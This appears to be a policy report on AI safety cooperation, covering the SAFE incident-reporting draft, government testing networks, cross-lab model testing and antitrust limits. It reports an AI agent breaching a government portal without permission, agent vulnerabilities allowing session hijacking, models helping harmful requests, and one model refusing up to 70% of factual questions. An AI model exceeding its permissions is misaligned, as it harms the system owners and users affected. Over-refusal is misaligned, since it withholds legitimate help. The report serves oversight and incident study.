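The alliance's most ambitious plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would let organisations share information about security incidents involving AI. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the organisations that wrote the draft rules, which were published for public comment on 4 August.

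Under the draft, members would have to report any case in which an AI system got into someone else's computers without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected it had no permission to do so. This would apply even if the system "believed" it was in a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive describe the deadlines.

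| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers whose data it has credibly exposed |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

Members would also record the agent's instructions, actions and permissions, and report certain near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across organisations and recommend ways to prevent them.

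A recent case suggests how much difference the deadlines could make. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI identified the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. It accepts that it should have acted faster. A four-business-day limit would have required OpenAI to report to SAFE by 4 September, even if it had identified the breach on the last day of August.

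But OpenAI is not a member, and analysts would learn much less from the exchange without the leading developers. Suppose a failure happens five times a year across the industry, and analysts have to see it twice to recognise a pattern. If SAFE's members ran 30% of all agents and reported everything, its analysts would have a 47% chance of seeing the failure at least twice in a year. If members ran 90%, the chance would be more than 99%.

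Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE was modelled on NASA's confidential reports from pilots. But SAFE doesn't give companies the kind of legal protection that pilots get, so a member's report could be used as evidence in a lawsuit against that member. Julien Soriano, also of Nvidia, said there had been very little pushback, but companies may be less willing to report incidents that embarrass them. SAFE was still a draft in September, so nobody yet knew how often members would meet its deadlines.

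An outside researcher who finds a flaw in one model may need to warn a dozen companies, each with its own form, because an attack that works on one model often works on others. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, a shared system for sending one report to many organisations. Its designers surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that they often left out questions a company needs answered to judge how urgent a flaw is.

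### A government consortium with over 200 members

The US government set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 to help its new AI Safety Institute develop ways to test AI and manage its risks. More than 200 organisations joined, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as universities and civil-society groups. Members signed a cooperative research agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the consortium, and contributed expertise, data or tools. Working groups covered five subjects, including dangerous capabilities and AI-generated media.

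NIST published guidance on some of the same subjects, including a 2024 report on detecting and labelling AI-generated content. The consortium's contribution is hard to gauge, because NIST also consulted the public and could have written the guidance without a formal membership scheme.

An election can also change the aims of a consortium that depends on a government. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and prioritized reducing "ideological bias". In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness.

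The clearest example of government testing that changed a product came from CAISI's direct work with OpenAI. In 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another attack, let an intruder take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI could work this quickly because it had access to the product and a contact at the company who could order a repair, and it did not need a 200-member consortium for either.

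### What government testers learned from joint tests

Nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) explains that states differ over what "safety" means, partly because they have different political values. The network has concentrated on the narrower question of whether testers in different countries get the same result from the same model.

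The American, British and Singaporean institutes first tried this on Llama 3.1 405B, testing its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. They found that seemingly minor differences in how they set up the model and the test could change the model's score. A regulator comparing two scores might therefore conclude that a model had become more dangerous when only the testers' settings had changed.

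In a larger exercise led by Singapore, institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. People and a language model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and so did the reliability of the model's judgements compared with those of human reviewers. The institutes recommended clearer instructions for human judges and translations that fit the local culture.

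High agreement between judges can be misleading when harmful answers are rare. If two judges each label 5% of answers harmful at random, they will agree on 90.5% of answers (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), although neither can recognise harm. Testers should therefore report both the overall agreement rate and the rate for answers that at least one judge flagged.

A third exercise, in 2025, covered agents that might leak information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The participants focused on problems with the test methods rather than on ranking the models. An agent's result can depend on how many attempts and how much computing time testers allow, so testers have more settings to agree on than with a chatbot. All three exercises could make later tests more reliable, but none was designed to find a specific fault and get a developer to fix it.

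The network now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members can publish their methods openly because a method for comparing judges gives an attacker little help.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that develop frontier models can be members. The members pay for the forum and, together with several philanthropists, committed more than $10 million to a fund for independent safety research.

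The forum publishes technical papers on topics such as testing for biological risks. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. They share this information confidentially, so outsiders can read the forum's general advice but can't see how many warnings its members exchange or whether anyone acts on them.

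However, outsiders can see that the forum has not solved the problem of informing non-members about incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, says that the public learned of the serious incidents of 2026 only through independent research and disclosures by developers, victims and government testers. GovAI adds that California did not consider the Hugging Face breach serious enough to trigger its reporting law, and that the European Union's rules don't require an independent investigation.

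### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual filters turned off. They published the results that August.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more of them but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests. Although it had no commercial reason to do so, Anthropic also reported that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in its simulated tests.

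A rival testing a company's models is likely to have different blind spots from the company, but it may also use tests that suit its own models. Anthropic had built its methods while studying Claude, so those methods may have missed faults specific to OpenAI's systems. Each company published its findings about the other, which made it harder for either to hide a bad result.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 flattered users less, made fewer false statements and resisted misuse better. The exercise can't have contributed much to these improvements, because OpenAI released GPT-5 only weeks afterwards and was already working on those problems.

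Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the companies tested only released models, and suggests that they may have feared scrutiny from competition authorities if they tested unreleased ones. Another, simpler explanation is that neither wanted a competitor to study its next product. If so, changing the law would not be enough, and the companies might need an independent tester to examine unreleased models.

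### Cooperation with Google and a planned standards body

By September 2026 the cooperation had grown to include Google. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared this to how airlines work together on safety. The report contains no results from the work.

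The three companies are also planning a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they are considering a self-regulator like the one that oversees American brokers, which Stan (2026) identifies as FINRA in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel its members and is supervised by a government agency. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the AI companies' body would have no government oversight, and they hoped to launch it by early 2027.

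Drawing on The Information's account, 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the planned body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not face its first assessments, but could come under its standards if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the standards would make it harder for developers of open models to compete. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem.

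### How competition law limits cooperation

Section 1 of America's Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead discusses which approach might apply to different forms of safety cooperation.

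Joint testing and warnings about dangerous flaws would probably come under the rule of reason, since they leave each company free to decide what to sell. A joint pause is legally much riskier, because developers who agree to stop work on a type of model until it is safe are also agreeing to limit what they produce, which is a classic violation of the Act. Felstead thinks such a pause could be the most useful safety measure available.

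Legal uncertainty can discourage companies from cooperating even when a court would eventually allow it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that sharing a safety method will cost it $500 million in a legal case, an expected cost of $10 million. If sharing would save the company $4 million and everyone else $100 million, the company probably won't share the method.

Felstead proposes several remedies:

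| Reform | What it would do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Protect joint research, and allow temporary pauses linked to a specific danger | Congress would have to change the Act, which excludes agreements to limit output |
| Create an exemption like the one for cybersecurity information | Let developers share warnings about AI risks without breaking competition law | It would cover information, not pauses |
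| Issue new guidelines | Show which safety projects the authorities would leave alone | Guidelines don't bind courts or stop private lawsuits |
| Ask the Justice Department for a business review | Give companies the department's view of a specific plan | Each plan needs its own request |

If a project qualifies, the research act already limits successful claimants to their actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, so companies now have less advice than before.

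On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to make their products worse (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since it is legal for a company to slow down by itself.

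Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Altman's position is reasonable for swapping test results, and Amodei's is reasonable for agreeing on when to release a model, which carries much more legal risk.

Kitson reports that senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited antitrust exemption for sharing information about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. It would help with warnings but would not cover a pause. In the White House Accord of 29 September, six companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests the accord might work as the waiver Amodei wanted. The accord may reassure companies that the administration won't sue them, but it is voluntary and doesn't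 change the Sherman Act or prevent their customers from suing.

### Whether membership is cheap publicity

Critics say that companies join these groups because it looks good and requires little of them. When Tech.eu's reporter put this to Weatherford, he answered that success depended on the participants and pointed to how many there were. That reply is weak, because we would also expect many members if joining were easy. GitLab described its membership as an extension of existing work, which also suggests that some members don't have to change much.

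The charge is less convincing where members have accepted results they might not like. MLCommons published grades for its own members' models, and OpenAI and Anthropic each let a competitor publish criticism. Such results put a company's reputation at risk, though they don't prove that anything became safer. The Open Secure AI Alliance has yet to show much by this standard. It would if a member reported an embarrassing incident within four days and other members changed their systems in response.

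Companies may also join to influence the law. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Infosecurity Magazine that many such initiatives try to set standards before governments do. Weatherford partly confirmed this when he said that Nvidia wanted "to get ahead of the conversation" about new laws. Lawmakers should probably not treat a draft code as a substitute for binding rules, though this motive doesn't make the alliance's tools less useful.

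### Who sets the agenda

A related criticism is that the largest firms choose which problems a group works on. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits if companies regard open models as secure. *AI security has to be built in the open*, on the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, argues that open systems help defenders and spread competition to chips and applications. The standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning has the opposite bias, because sellers of closed models would write rules that developers of open models might later have to meet.

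The members' main answer is neutral management. The Linux Foundation now runs the Open Secure AI Alliance, and under SAFE's draft rules no single vendor should control the findings. This helps, but a neutral manager can choose only among the proposals it receives, and large companies can assign more staff to writing them. The US safety institute's consortium had a much broader membership, but the government still changed its priorities.

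Governments have begun to propose arrangements that would depend less on the industry. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small trial in which countries would share reports of AI incidents (The Straits Times, *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). He pointed out that most information about AI safety now comes from developers, although businesses and governments that use AI also see failures. In November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration promising early warnings and some independent testing (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration.

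### Why the groups keep some information secret

Even the groups that campaign for openness keep some things private, for reasons that depend on what they share.

| What a group withholds | Why | What it can publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Official test questions | Developers could train on them | Rules for judging answers, sample questions and grades |
| Details of a successful attack | Others could repeat it before developers fix the flaw | A general description, and details after the repair |
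| The name of an organisation that reports an incident | It might stop reporting if it expected lawsuits or bad publicity | Anonymous lessons and totals |
| Information about an unreleased model | Competitors could use it | Safety results once the model is on sale |

Secrecy creates a competition-law problem for developers, because customers and regulators have more reason to suspect private meetings between rivals than a published standard. Developers could reduce that suspicion by publishing the subjects they discuss and letting an independent organisation handle the details. They would also need to keep prices and release dates out of the discussions.

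Much of the secrecy could be temporary. MLCommons could publish its official questions after replacing them, so that outsiders could check past grades for mistakes. SAFE's draft already asks for a public account within 30 days, but its security, legal and investigative exceptions could cover almost any serious incident. The exchange could require members who use an exception to set a publication date, and report each year how many accounts were overdue.
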